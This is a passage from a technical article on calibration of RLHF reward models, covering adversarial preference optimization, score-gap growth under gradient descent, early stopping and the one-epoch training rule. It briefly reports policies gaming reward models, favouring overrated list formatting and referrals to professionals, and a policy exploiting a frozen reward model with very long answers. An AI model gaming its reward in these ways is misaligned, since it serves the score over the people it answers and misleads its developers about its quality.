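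In their experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance from the starting policy, according to two separate AI judges. It also reduced the policy's use of shortcuts that the reward model scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. This counts against the order argument but supports Bai and colleagues' doubts about using the raw score. Even if the probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 were both perfectly calibrated, the raw score would still heavily reward the trivial improvement from one to the other.

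Soft best-of-N is a variant of best-of-N that depends on the scale of the scores. It picks one of the N samples at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores, so overconfident scores make its choices too predictable. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) shows that soft best-of-N can match the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

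### Uses that need probabilities

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for such disputes. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, which is harmless for a given use if they all lead to the same result. By this test, an error in scale is harmless for ordinary best-of-N selection, but not for several other uses.

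Calibration matters when a developer applies a threshold to score gaps. Suppose a developer replaces an existing answer only if at least 80% of people would prefer the new one, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 in a calibrated model. If the reward model triples every gap, a true gap of 0.46 is enough, and the developer will accept answers that as few as 61% of people prefer. The developer would fix this by raising the threshold, but finding the right level requires labelled pairs and amounts to calibrating the model at that one point.

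The scale of the scores also matters when reward models are combined, even in best-of-N selection. Wang and colleagues give an example with separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each quality. Another has a 0.45 chance on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their raw scores both add up to about 4.4. If the harmlessness model's scores were three times too large, the totals would be 8.8 and 13.6, and best-of-N would choose the less helpful answer.

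Choosing different weights for the two models would correct that error, much as retuning β does. Wang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying them. If the two judgements are independent and the probabilities are right, the product is the chance that an answer is good on both counts, which is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. Adding the logarithms beat a weighted sum of raw scores in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

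Probabilities can also help developers choose which pairs to send to human labellers. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound in which a small error in a preference probability p produces an error in the score gap roughly proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)). This factor is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.99, which favours pairs with similar rewards. But when they built each pair from the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, the reward models trained on those pairs often failed to improve selection. The most useful pairs may therefore lie between near ties and obvious wins. An overconfident model would make these pairs harder to find because it would give many contested pairs probabilities near 0 or 1.

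Estimating win rates, the use Bai and colleagues had in mind, depends most directly on probabilities, though a win rate can be defined without them. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average of its rank-based rewards, described earlier, is the trained policy's win rate as judged by the reward model. This win rate stays the same under any increasing transformation of the rewards, but it counts a narrow win the same as a decisive one. If a policy beat its starting point by a calibrated score gap of 0.1 in every comparison, this win rate would be 100%, but people would prefer its answers only about 52% of the time.

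## Adversarial Preference Optimization: accuracy and calibration error rise together

Bai and colleagues tested reward models trained for a single pass through a fixed dataset. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy and ECE for reward models that they updated over several rounds while the policy also changed. Every updated model ranked answers more accurately than the baseline but had a higher calibration error.

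Adversarial Preference Optimization (APO) is a way to keep a reward model accurate as the policy's answers drift away from those in the training data. Developers can collect human comparisons of the new answers, but this is slow and expensive. Cheng and colleagues instead borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. In APO, the policy learns to write answers that score highly, while the reward model learns to score answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, above the policy's own. Training alternates between the two models.

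At each update, the reward model minimises

loss = L(human pairs) + 0.1 × L(GPT-4 pairs)

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss. In a GPT-4 pair, GPT-4's answer counts as the chosen one and the policy's answer as the rejected one. The weight of 0.1 comes from Linear95/APO, the project's code repository. The paper presents the first term as a regularizer that keeps the model's preference probabilities Q close to the true human probabilities P, as measured by the KL divergence:

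KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log P − Σ P log Q

The first sum doesn't depend on the reward model, and the rest is the cross-entropy loss on human pairs. So the "regularizer" is ordinary reward model training, to which APO adds the GPT-4 pairs.

All the reward models were derived from LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, and each training run made one pass through its data. The human pairs came from 20,000 prompts in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, Anthropic's public release of the comparisons described earlier. For each prompt, the researchers sampled four answers from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, which gave up to 80,000 GPT-4 pairs. About 5,000 requests to GPT-4 failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules, and the researchers replaced many of the missing answers with stock refusals. For 1,700 prompts that still had no reply, they used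 the better answer in the original dataset.

They tested each reward model on about 4,700 held-out human pairs:

| Reward model | Training started from | GPT-4 pairs | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | LLaMA-7B | No | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Continued training | Base | No | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| Retrained, round 1 | LLaMA-7B | Yes | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| Retrained, round 2 | LLaMA-7B | Yes | 67.07% | 0.025 |
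| Retrained, round 3 | LLaMA-7B | Yes | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| Sequential, round 1 | Base | Yes | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Sequential, round 2 | Sequential, round 1 | Yes | 63.61% | 0.087 |
| Sequential, round 3 | Sequential, round 2 | Yes | 64.23% | 0.093 |

These ECE figures are too low to have come from the faulty calculation that always lists the chosen answer first. For a model with 63% accuracy, that calculation gives an ECE of at least about 0.185, because the model assigns the chosen answer a probability below 0.5 on the 37% of pairs it gets wrong.

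### A second pass through the same pairs

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison in the table because the researchers added no new answers. They kept training the finished base model on human pairs, apparently in a second pass through the same 20,000 prompts. ECE more than doubled, and accuracy rose by half a point.

The half-point gain is about 23 pairs out of 4,700. The standard error of each model's accuracy is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 4,700), or about 0.7 points, which is larger than the gain. But both models ranked the same pairs, so the standard error of the difference between their accuracies depends on how many pairs they ranked differently. If they differed on 10% of pairs, it would be about 0.46 points, roughly the size of the gain. The gain would reach two standard errors only if they differed on fewer than 3% of pairs.

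The evidence for the calibration loss is stronger. Cheng and colleagues also tested every model on a development set of 10,000 other pairs, where continued training raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.038, almost the same increase as on the test set. As on the test set, accuracy also rose, by 0.37 points. If the researchers used ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.01 on 4,700 pairs, so the base model was already close to the best score it could get.

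The second pass seems to have damaged calibration with little or no gain in accuracy. The next section explains why longer training can widen score gaps without changing most rankings. Each figure comes from one training run, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between runs.

### Starting again or carrying on

Adding GPT-4 pairs raised ECE by about the same amount from either starting point, by 0.014 when training began from LLaMA-7B (base versus retrained, round 1) and by 0.016 when it began from the base model (continued training versus sequential, round 1). But accuracy rose by 3.7 points in the first case and only 0.6 in the second.

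Other studies have also found that neural networks do worse when training continues from an earlier checkpoint. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) split datasets randomly in half and gave networks the halves one after the other. These networks did clearly worse on new data than networks trained on all the data from a random start. Logistic regression hardly suffered, because its loss is convex and training moves toward the same minimum from any starting point. Training only the final layer of a reward model amounts to fitting a logistic regression, so sequential updates should do less harm there than in APO, where the researchers trained the whole network. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) later confirmed the effect and found that methods that reduced training loss faster didn't improve results on unseen data. A developer who watches only the training loss could therefore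 miss the problem.

Starting again discarded less in APO because the retrained models still began from a pretrained language model. They lost only what the base model had learned from one pass through 20,000 prompts, and they could relearn it in the next pass.

The gap in calibration widened in later rounds. ECE stayed between 0.025 and 0.033 for the retrained models, with no clear trend, but reached 0.093 for the sequential one. The amount of training may partly explain this. If each update included the human pairs once, the sequential model had trained on them four times by round three, and each retrained model had trained on them once. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the starting point from that of repeated passes.

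The paper doesn't report whether the errors were overconfident or underconfident, though overconfidence is far more likely after repeated training. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence in the favoured answer is its accuracy plus its ECE. On this assumption the models compare as follows:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.0% | 64.9% |
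| Continued training | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| Retrained, round 1 | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Sequential, round 1 | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| Retrained, round 3 | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Sequential, round 3 | 64.2% | 73.5% |

In round one, the retrained and sequential models would have been almost equally confident, so nearly all of the difference in their ECE would come from the retrained model being right more often. By round three, the sequential model would also have been more confident, without having become more accurate.

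The accuracy gains within the retrained series also need some caution. Accuracy rose by 0.83 points from round one to round three, not much more than one standard error. The researchers trained another first-round model on samples from a second policy, LLaMA-2 given the same instruction training as Alpaca. This model reached 67.05% accuracy with an ECE of 0.037, so changing the source of the rejected answers changed the results about as much as a further round did. But the gain of more than three points from the base model to any retrained model is too large to be sampling error.

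That jump required new information from GPT-4, and human labels could add more. Cheng and colleagues trained another reward model on the whole Helpful and Harmless training set, about 86,000 prompts, to evaluate policies. It reached 72.34% accuracy with an ECE of 0.010, beating the base model on both measures. That ECE is about as low as possible on a test set of this size. Reusing old pairs or adding GPT-4 pairs had raised accuracy but worsened calibration, whereas training on four times as many human comparisons improved both.

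The same model had an accuracy of 75.69% and an ECE of 0.025 on the development set, which was part of its training data. If its average confidence was about 73% on both sets, it was slightly overconfident on the test pairs and underconfident by about 2.4 points on the development pairs.

### Training without the human pairs, and with a different loss

Cheng and colleagues removed the regularizer, which left only the GPT-4 pairs. Accuracy on human comparisons fell to 56.58% and ECE rose to 0.167. They judged this model too poor to train a policy with.

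Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied a similar game and proved a result that helps to explain the collapse. Suppose that a reward model trains only on pairs in which a teacher's answer always beats the policy's. If τ(y) is the teacher's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the policy's, the best possible score is

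r(y) = log(τ(y) / π(y)) + constant

In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the policy does the reverse. The probability that the teacher gives A and the policy gives B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that the teacher gives B and the policy gives A is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds in favour of A are therefore 16 to 1, so the score gap is log 16, or 2.77, and the preference probability is 0.94. It would be 0.94 even if people liked both answers equally. The score measures how typical an answer is of the teacher, which matches human preference only to the extent that people prefer the answers the teacher gives more often than the policy does.

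The GPT-4 pairs in APO therefore move the scores away from the log-odds of human preference, and the human pairs move them back. This is a second possible reason for the higher ECE of the retrained models, which made only one pass through the human pairs. GPT-4's response is always labelled as preferred, while the human labels are often contested, and the model may carry some of the certainty it learns from the GPT-4 pairs over to the human pairs.

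The other variant kept the human pairs but trained on the GPT-4 pairs with the game's original objective, which is to maximise the average score gap between GPT-4's answers and the policy's, much as a Wasserstein GAN does. The researchers normally replaced this objective with the logistic loss for stability. Under the original objective, the incentive to widen a gap is the same at every gap size, whereas under the logistic loss it fades as the gap grows, and at a gap of 3 it is about 5% of its maximum.

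The Wasserstein-style model reached 63.94% accuracy with an ECE of 0.067. Cheng and colleagues describe its accuracy as slightly worse and its calibration as significantly worse, and take this as evidence that the logistic loss prevents overfitting. The model did worse than both the retrained model of round one and the sequential model, but by different amounts. Its accuracy was 2.8 points lower than the retrained model's, and its ECE was twice as high. Compared with the sequential model, its accuracy was only 0.2 points lower and its ECE 0.010 higher.

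### What happened to the policies

In the first round, the more accurate and less calibrated reward models produced better policies. The researchers scored four sampled answers per prompt and used the scores in three training methods. Rejection sampling trains the policy on the best answer, RRHF trains it to rank the answers in the order of their scores, and DPO trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. On the scale of the evaluation model trained on the full dataset, Alpaca's average scores were:

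| Training method | With the base reward model | With the APO reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.204 | 1.251 |
| RRHF | 1.338 | 1.543 |
| DPO | 1.842 | 1.916 |

All three methods use only the order of the scores, so these results can't show how much the extra calibration error would harm reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues found this training too slow for their resources and list its absence as a limitation. The gain with rejection sampling was also small. Simply fine-tuning Alpaca on the GPT-4 answers gave a score of 1.670, well above both figures in that row.

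Cheng and colleagues continued for three rounds with rejection sampling only. Policies trained with the retrained reward models increased their lead over the ordinary baseline each round. The sequential reward model produced the highest-scoring policy in round two but failed to improve the policy in round three. The paper mentions this reward model's notably higher calibration errors in the same sentence as the failure.

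There is little evidence that calibration error caused the sequential model's failure. Its ECE was 0.087 in the round that it led and 0.093 in the round that it failed, and its test accuracy was slightly higher in the failed round. Overconfidence alone couldn't have changed which answers rejection sampling selected. The reward model must have ranked the policy's answers badly, or the policy's training must have gone wrong in some other way. High ECE could still be a symptom of overfitting that also harmed the rankings, but one failed run can't establish this. The evaluation scores also came from other reward models, which make errors too.

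Sequential updating has worked for much longer in another study. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used almost the same adversarial setup with answers from GPT-5-Chat, continually updating one reward model alongside the policy. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps. When they froze the reward model instead, the policy learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They trained the policy with GRPO, which discards the scale of the rewards, so growing overconfidence in the reward model might have done little harm.

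Ma and colleagues suggest that sequential updates have a different weakness, which is that a reward model trained only on the policy's newest answers can forget faults that the policy no longer shows but could show again. Filling half of each batch with comparisons from earlier in training raised the resulting policies' win rates by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points. The reward model's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once, compared with six times without the old comparisons. APO's sequential model was still trained on the human pairs, but its rejected answers came from the current policy, so forgetting might have contributed to its failure.

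Accuracy and ECE on the Helpful and Harmless test set could miss such a problem, because those answers came from Anthropic's models, not Alpaca. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a more direct check for questions with known answers, comparing the rewards with the answer key on 25,600 of the policy's own answers per run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. A similar check in round three of APO could have shown whether the sequential model was overrating the policy's new answers. For open-ended conversation, though, it would have required new human labels, the expense that Cheng and colleagues were trying to avoid.

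## Why score gaps keep growing: gradient descent on separable data

In the adversarial experiments, a second pass through the same human comparisons more than doubled a reward model's calibration error but barely changed its accuracy. The simplest explanation comes from logistic regression, because training a reward model with frozen internal states is logistic regression, and theorems about the method apply directly to that case.

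### A gradient that never reaches zero

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction of steepest descent. For a pair with score gap g = r(chosen) − r(rejected), the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), and its slope is

−1 / (1 + exp(g)) = −(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. The slope has size 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.047 at a gap of 3 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. It becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so the loss on a correctly ranked pair always falls a little further if its gap widens.

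The size of a training step in the final layer depends on both the slope and the distance between the internal states of the two answers. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) derives that layer's gradient as the prediction error times this distance. Two pairs with the same error can therefore change the weights by very different amounts, and a pair of similar answers changes them least.

Incorrectly ranked pairs pull the weights the other way, and the two forces can balance. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 75 prefer A, the loss is lowest at p = 0.75, a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. But the forces can't balance if the data is linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit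 Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with small enough steps then drives the training loss to zero and the norm of the weights (their length as a vector) to infinity.

Their proof takes the dot product of the gradient with any weights that separate the data. Every pair contributes a term of the same sign, so the gradient can't be zero while the model's weights are finite. Gradient descent on a smooth loss drives the gradient toward zero, which can only happen here if the weights keep growing without limit.

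Training data can be separable even when the labels are arbitrary. If the final layer has at least as many weights as there are training pairs, and the differences between the two responses' internal states are linearly independent across pairs, some choice of weights gives every pair a gap of exactly 1 in favor of the response labeled as preferred. The internal state of LLaMA-7B has 4,096 numbers, so its final layer alone could fit arbitrary labels on about that many pairs. Training the whole network makes it possible to fit far more. Contradictory labels on identical pairs would prevent a perfect fit, but many preference datasets contain each pair only once.

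The gaps grow slowly. Suppose that the training set is a single pair, and its gap grows at a rate equal to the size of the slope, which is close to exp(−g) when the gap is large. The solution of dg/dt = exp(−g) is g = log(t + constant), so training for ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap. Soudry and colleagues prove the general version, in which the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

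The vector ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Pairs with small gaps determine the direction of ŵ because they dominate the gradient late in training. The slope of the loss at a gap of 5 is about 150 times the slope at a gap of 10.

The training loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ only as 1/log t. Some rankings can therefore still change long after the training loss has become negligible.

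*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to reward models with frozen internal states. The paper proves that after a finite number of steps, the model correctly ranks every new pair that ŵ ranks correctly. By the same reasoning, the model eventually misranks every pair that ŵ misranks. Preference accuracy then stops changing, but the score gaps keep growing.

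### The cost of the remaining mistakes

Larger gaps increase the loss on held-out pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. If the gap on such a pair has size m and the developer multiplies all scores by c, the loss is log(1 + exp(cm)), which is close to cm when cm is large. On a correctly ranked pair, the loss goes to zero as c grows.

Suppose a model ranks all training pairs and 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a score gap of the same size on every pair.

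| Size of the gap | Confidence | Training loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 | 70% | 0.624 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.356 | 70% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 70% | 0.727 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 70% | 1.218 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 70% | 2.400 | 0.30 |

The training loss falls with every row of the table, while the held-out loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. In this example, the slope of the held-out loss with respect to the gap is confidence minus accuracy, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal. When gaps differ between pairs, the best common scale makes overconfidence, weighted by the size of the gap, average to zero.

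ECE can't rise above 0.30 in this example, because even a model that is certain about everything is right 70% of the time. But the held-out loss has no upper limit. Soudry and colleagues prove that it grows at least as fast as log t if ŵ misranks even one held-out example.

"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" concludes that developers should use the validation error rate, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training, because the rise in loss reflects only the growing weight norm and the model may still be improving. This is reasonable advice for a developer who needs only rankings. The growing norm is a problem, however, if the developer will use the probabilities or train a policy on the scores with a fixed KL penalty.

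### The same pattern in deep networks

Guo and colleagues made the first well-known observation of this pattern in deep networks. In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, the loss on test images rose while the error rate kept falling. They trained on 45,000 images, kept 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000. The network used stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. They cut the learning rate for the second time at epoch 375.

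Their results for fully trained networks fit the explanation that score gaps keep growing. A network of this design had an ECE of 0.127 on CIFAR-100, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.010. Temperature scaling divides all the outputs by one number, so nearly all the error was in their scale. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. The researchers suggested that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, but they said they couldn't claim causality.

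They also found that deeper and wider networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that this trend had not continued, and that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. But they compared finished models, so their result doesn't show that calibration stops getting worse within a single training run.

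Soudry and colleagues followed one run for much longer, training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories. These are three of the epochs they reported:

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

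The norm grew about as the theory predicts. It rose by 6.7 over an eightfold increase in epochs and by 7.2 over a tenfold increase. Almost all the improvement in validation error came by epoch 400, before the network had fitted every training image. The next 3,600 epochs reduced the error by only 0.2 points, which could be chance, and raised the validation loss by more than half.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, separated the test loss of correctly and incorrectly classified images. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and cut the learning rate after epoch 150. From then on, the average loss rose only because of the misclassified images, on which the network became more and more confident in the wrong category. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The researchers also compared several ways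 of choosing a checkpoint:

| Checkpoint with the lowest validation... | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 0.017 |
| Loss | 153 | 6.69% | 0.023 |
| Error | 344 | 5.00% | 0.045 |

The most accurate checkpoint came almost 200 epochs after the best-calibrated one. It made about a third fewer mistakes, but its ECE was more than two and a half times as high.

Mukhoti and colleagues then replaced the usual loss, −log p, with focal loss, which multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ so that the gradient fades faster as the network becomes confident. With two categories, the calculation for a single pair gives a gap that grows like log t / (γ + 1), a quarter of the usual speed when γ is 3. They used γ = 5 on images for which the network gave the correct category a low probability and γ = 3 on the rest. After 350 epochs, the classification error was 4.98% and the ECE 0.016,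 compared with 4.95% and 0.044 for ordinary training. This is better evidence of a causal link than the training curves, because the researchers weakened the gradient on confident predictions and most of the calibration error disappeared, while accuracy barely changed.

### Theorems on early stopping

These experiments don't show whether a well-chosen stopping point produces accurate probabilities or only less inaccurate ones. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, answer this question for logistic regression. In the language of preference pairs, let x be the difference between the internal states of answers A and B. They assume that x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and that people prefer A with probability

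1 / (1 + exp(−w* · x))

for some true weights w*. The Bradley-Terry model is then exactly right, and the internal states contain everything needed to predict preferences. They are mainly interested in cases where x varies in at least as many independent directions as there are training pairs, which makes the training data separable, and where labels are noisy, so that even the true weights misrank a constant share of new pairs.

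They define the calibration error of weights w as

C(w) = average of (predicted probability − true probability)²

Like the pairwise calibration of Halpern and colleagues, this compares the two probabilities on each pair, so it is stricter than ECE.

C also limits how badly a model can rank. Wu and colleagues show that

excess error ≤ 2√C ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

where "excess" means the amount above what the true weights would achieve on new data. If the excess loss is 0.02, C is at most 0.01 and accuracy is at most 20 points below the best possible. The reverse doesn't hold, as the earlier example of tripled scores showed.

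Their main positive result is that gradient descent from zero, stopped at a suitable step, has an excess loss that goes to zero as the number of training pairs grows. C then goes to zero too. The suitable step is the first at which the training loss falls to that of the true weights on the same data, or to that of a simplified version that keeps only their most important components. The true weights don't fit the training labels perfectly, because the labels are noisy. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, for instance, the true weights would have a training loss of about 0.61. A model's training loss can fall well below that level only if the model fits noise in the labels.

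Stopping there works because the weights are still small. Wu and colleagues prove that one step before stopping, the distance between the model's weights and the comparison weights is at most the norm of the comparison weights. The model's weights therefore have at most twice that norm, and weights of limited size can't fit much noise.

Without early stopping, the weights grow without limit in a fixed direction, as in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Every predicted probability therefore approaches 0 or 1, while the true probabilities stay in between. As a result, the loss on new pairs goes to infinity, and C stays above a positive constant no matter how many pairs the developer collects, as long as the data remain separable. If 70% of people prefer A, the squared error approaches 0.09 when the model favours A and 0.49 when it favours B. ECE approaches the share of pairs that the model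 misranks, as in the table of growing gaps.

They illustrate this with a simulation that has 1,000 training examples and 2,000 dimensions. The variance of dimension i is 1/i². The first 100 true weights are 1 and the other 1,900 are 0. The true score gap then has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and even the true weights would rank only about 71% of new pairs correctly, a realistic figure for preference data. The 1,900 irrelevant dimensions account for less than 1% of the variance, but they help the model fit every training label. When training stopped at a suitable point, the loss and error rate on new data were close to the best possible. Both grew once the model had fitted all the training labels.

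Training to convergence also worsens the error rate, and rescaling the scores can't fix that. Wu and colleagues study a class of problems in which few directions matter and there are somewhat more dimensions than examples. They prove that any model that fits all its training labels has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √(log n), where n is the number of examples. To halve that bound, a developer with 1,000 examples would need a trillion. An early-stopped model needs far fewer, and the number it needs grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks.

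Early stopping also resembles a penalty on the size of the weights. Wu and colleagues compare t gradient descent steps of size η with a penalty of (λ/2) × norm², where λ = 1/(ηt), so doubling the length of training is like halving λ. The two resulting weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and their norms differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. These bounds are loose, but they help explain why Guo and colleagues saw calibration improve with weight decay.

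### How far this applies to reward models

The stopping rule in the theorem requires the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so Wu and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time and not as a practical algorithm. The obvious substitute is to stop at the lowest validation loss. The theorem bounds the loss on new data at one particular checkpoint, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss should do at least as well, apart from sampling error in the held-out pairs. However, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different times, so this checkpoint can't minimize both.

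The assumptions about the data are also strong. The limit on excess loss still holds if preferences don't follow the logistic formula and the features are only roughly Gaussian. But excess loss is then measured against the best available weights, so a low value no longer guarantees calibrated probabilities. If no linear score can represent what people prefer, stopping training at the right time won't fix that.

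The assumption that internal states stay frozen is probably the least realistic, because developers usually train the whole network. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry training makes the norms of the internal states spread out excessively. Scores can therefore grow through the states as well as through the final layer's weights. According to Razin and colleagues, letting the states change adds terms to the training equations that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Their theory still matched their experiments on reward models trained in full, but those experiments tested predictions about accuracy on reworded answers, not calibration.

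The choice of optimiser matters less for calibration than for accuracy. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Soudry and colleagues show an example in which Adam doesn't converge to the max-margin direction, so it may produce different rankings from gradient descent. But on separable data, any method that drives the logistic loss to zero must make the score gaps grow without limit.

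A more practical objection is that reward models rarely train for long enough to reach this regime. After one pass, the evaluation model of Cheng and colleagues was only about 76% accurate on pairs from its own training data. The convergence theorems describe where longer training leads, but not how much damage a second or third pass does. The image experiments suggest that the damage can start early, since the validation loss in Soudry and colleagues' run was already rising while training error was above 1%.

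Overconfidence doesn't require separable data either. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when the logistic model is correct and there are many more examples than weights. With d weights and n examples, the calibration error is roughly proportional to d/n. In their formula, the error depends on the direction of the weights as well as their size. Suppose that the features are independent with variance 1, and that the true and fitted weights both have norm 2 but point 45 degrees apart. When the model predicts a probability of 0.88, the observed frequency is only about 0.74. The prediction is too high because part of the score gap comes from errors in the weights rather than people's preferences. Answers that appear in few comparisons cause related errors.

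Soudry and colleagues expect accuracy to keep improving on many datasets as the weights approach the max-margin direction, but in the simulation by Wu and colleagues it eventually gets worse. The two results are compatible because the max-margin direction can be better or worse than the direction the weights had earlier. Once the model has fitted every label, however, further training worsens calibration because the score gaps can only grow. The theory therefore allows accuracy to improve for a while as calibration deteriorates, but it gives no reason to expect this to continue indefinitely, and with further training both can get worse.

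## The one-epoch rule and training on softened labels

Most developers deal with growing score gaps crudely, by training the reward model for only one epoch, a single pass through the data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to avoid overfitting a small amount of human data, at most 60,000 comparisons per task. When new labels arrived, they reinitialized the reward model and trained it for one epoch on all the data collected so far.

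Later papers usually trace the one-epoch rule to the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers give 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They explained that the model "tends to overfit after a single epoch", so repeating answers within an epoch causes similar overfitting. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step improved both accuracy and loss on validation data. They still trained for only one epoch because further passes clearly raised the validation loss.

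A higher validation loss can come from worse rankings, worse probabilities or both, and a result in the same paper is a reason not to rely on it alone. The language models that the researchers fine-tuned on example answers also overfitted after one epoch, judging by validation loss. But longer training improved their reward scores and human ratings, so the researchers continued for 16 epochs.

Other developers adopted the rule for reward models. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports training for one epoch, after longer runs had overfitted in earlier experiments. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch, which the developers attribute to memorisation. They made one pass through about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then trained on about 350,000 better ones. Lambert still calls one epoch the most common practice.

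Some papers have trained for more than one epoch. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained for two to three epochs, until training loss and accuracy levelled off. In one analysis, *A Long Way to Go* trained for five epochs with no significant drop in accuracy on the evaluation pairs. The limit also seems to depend on how many weights are trained. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two epochs with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and validation loss levelled off during the second. For training the whole network, which overfits more easily, it used one epoch.

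### An answer compared only once

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) offer an explanation for the rule that involves rankings as well as confidence. Suppose a prompt has three answers, with true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. People compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. In both pairings, the true probability that they prefer A is 0.73.

With a thousand comparisons of A and B, the estimated gap between them should be about 1, with a standard error of 0.07. A and C are compared only once, so the result is always unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap widens, as on separable data. The gap therefore grows without bound, in the right direction if A wins (probability 0.73) and in the wrong direction if C wins (probability 0.27).

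If A wins, the model is overconfident but ranks the two answers correctly. If C wins, temperature scaling can't fix the error, because C would still have the highest score. Best-of-N selection would choose C whenever it appeared among the samples, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would push the policy towards it. The policy would end up with a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

The mistake would barely change preference accuracy. If held-out pairs came in the same proportions as the training pairs, only one in 1,001 would involve C, and misranking it would lower expected accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. The mistake matters more when training a policy, because optimization pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answer, however rarely that answer appeared in the comparisons.

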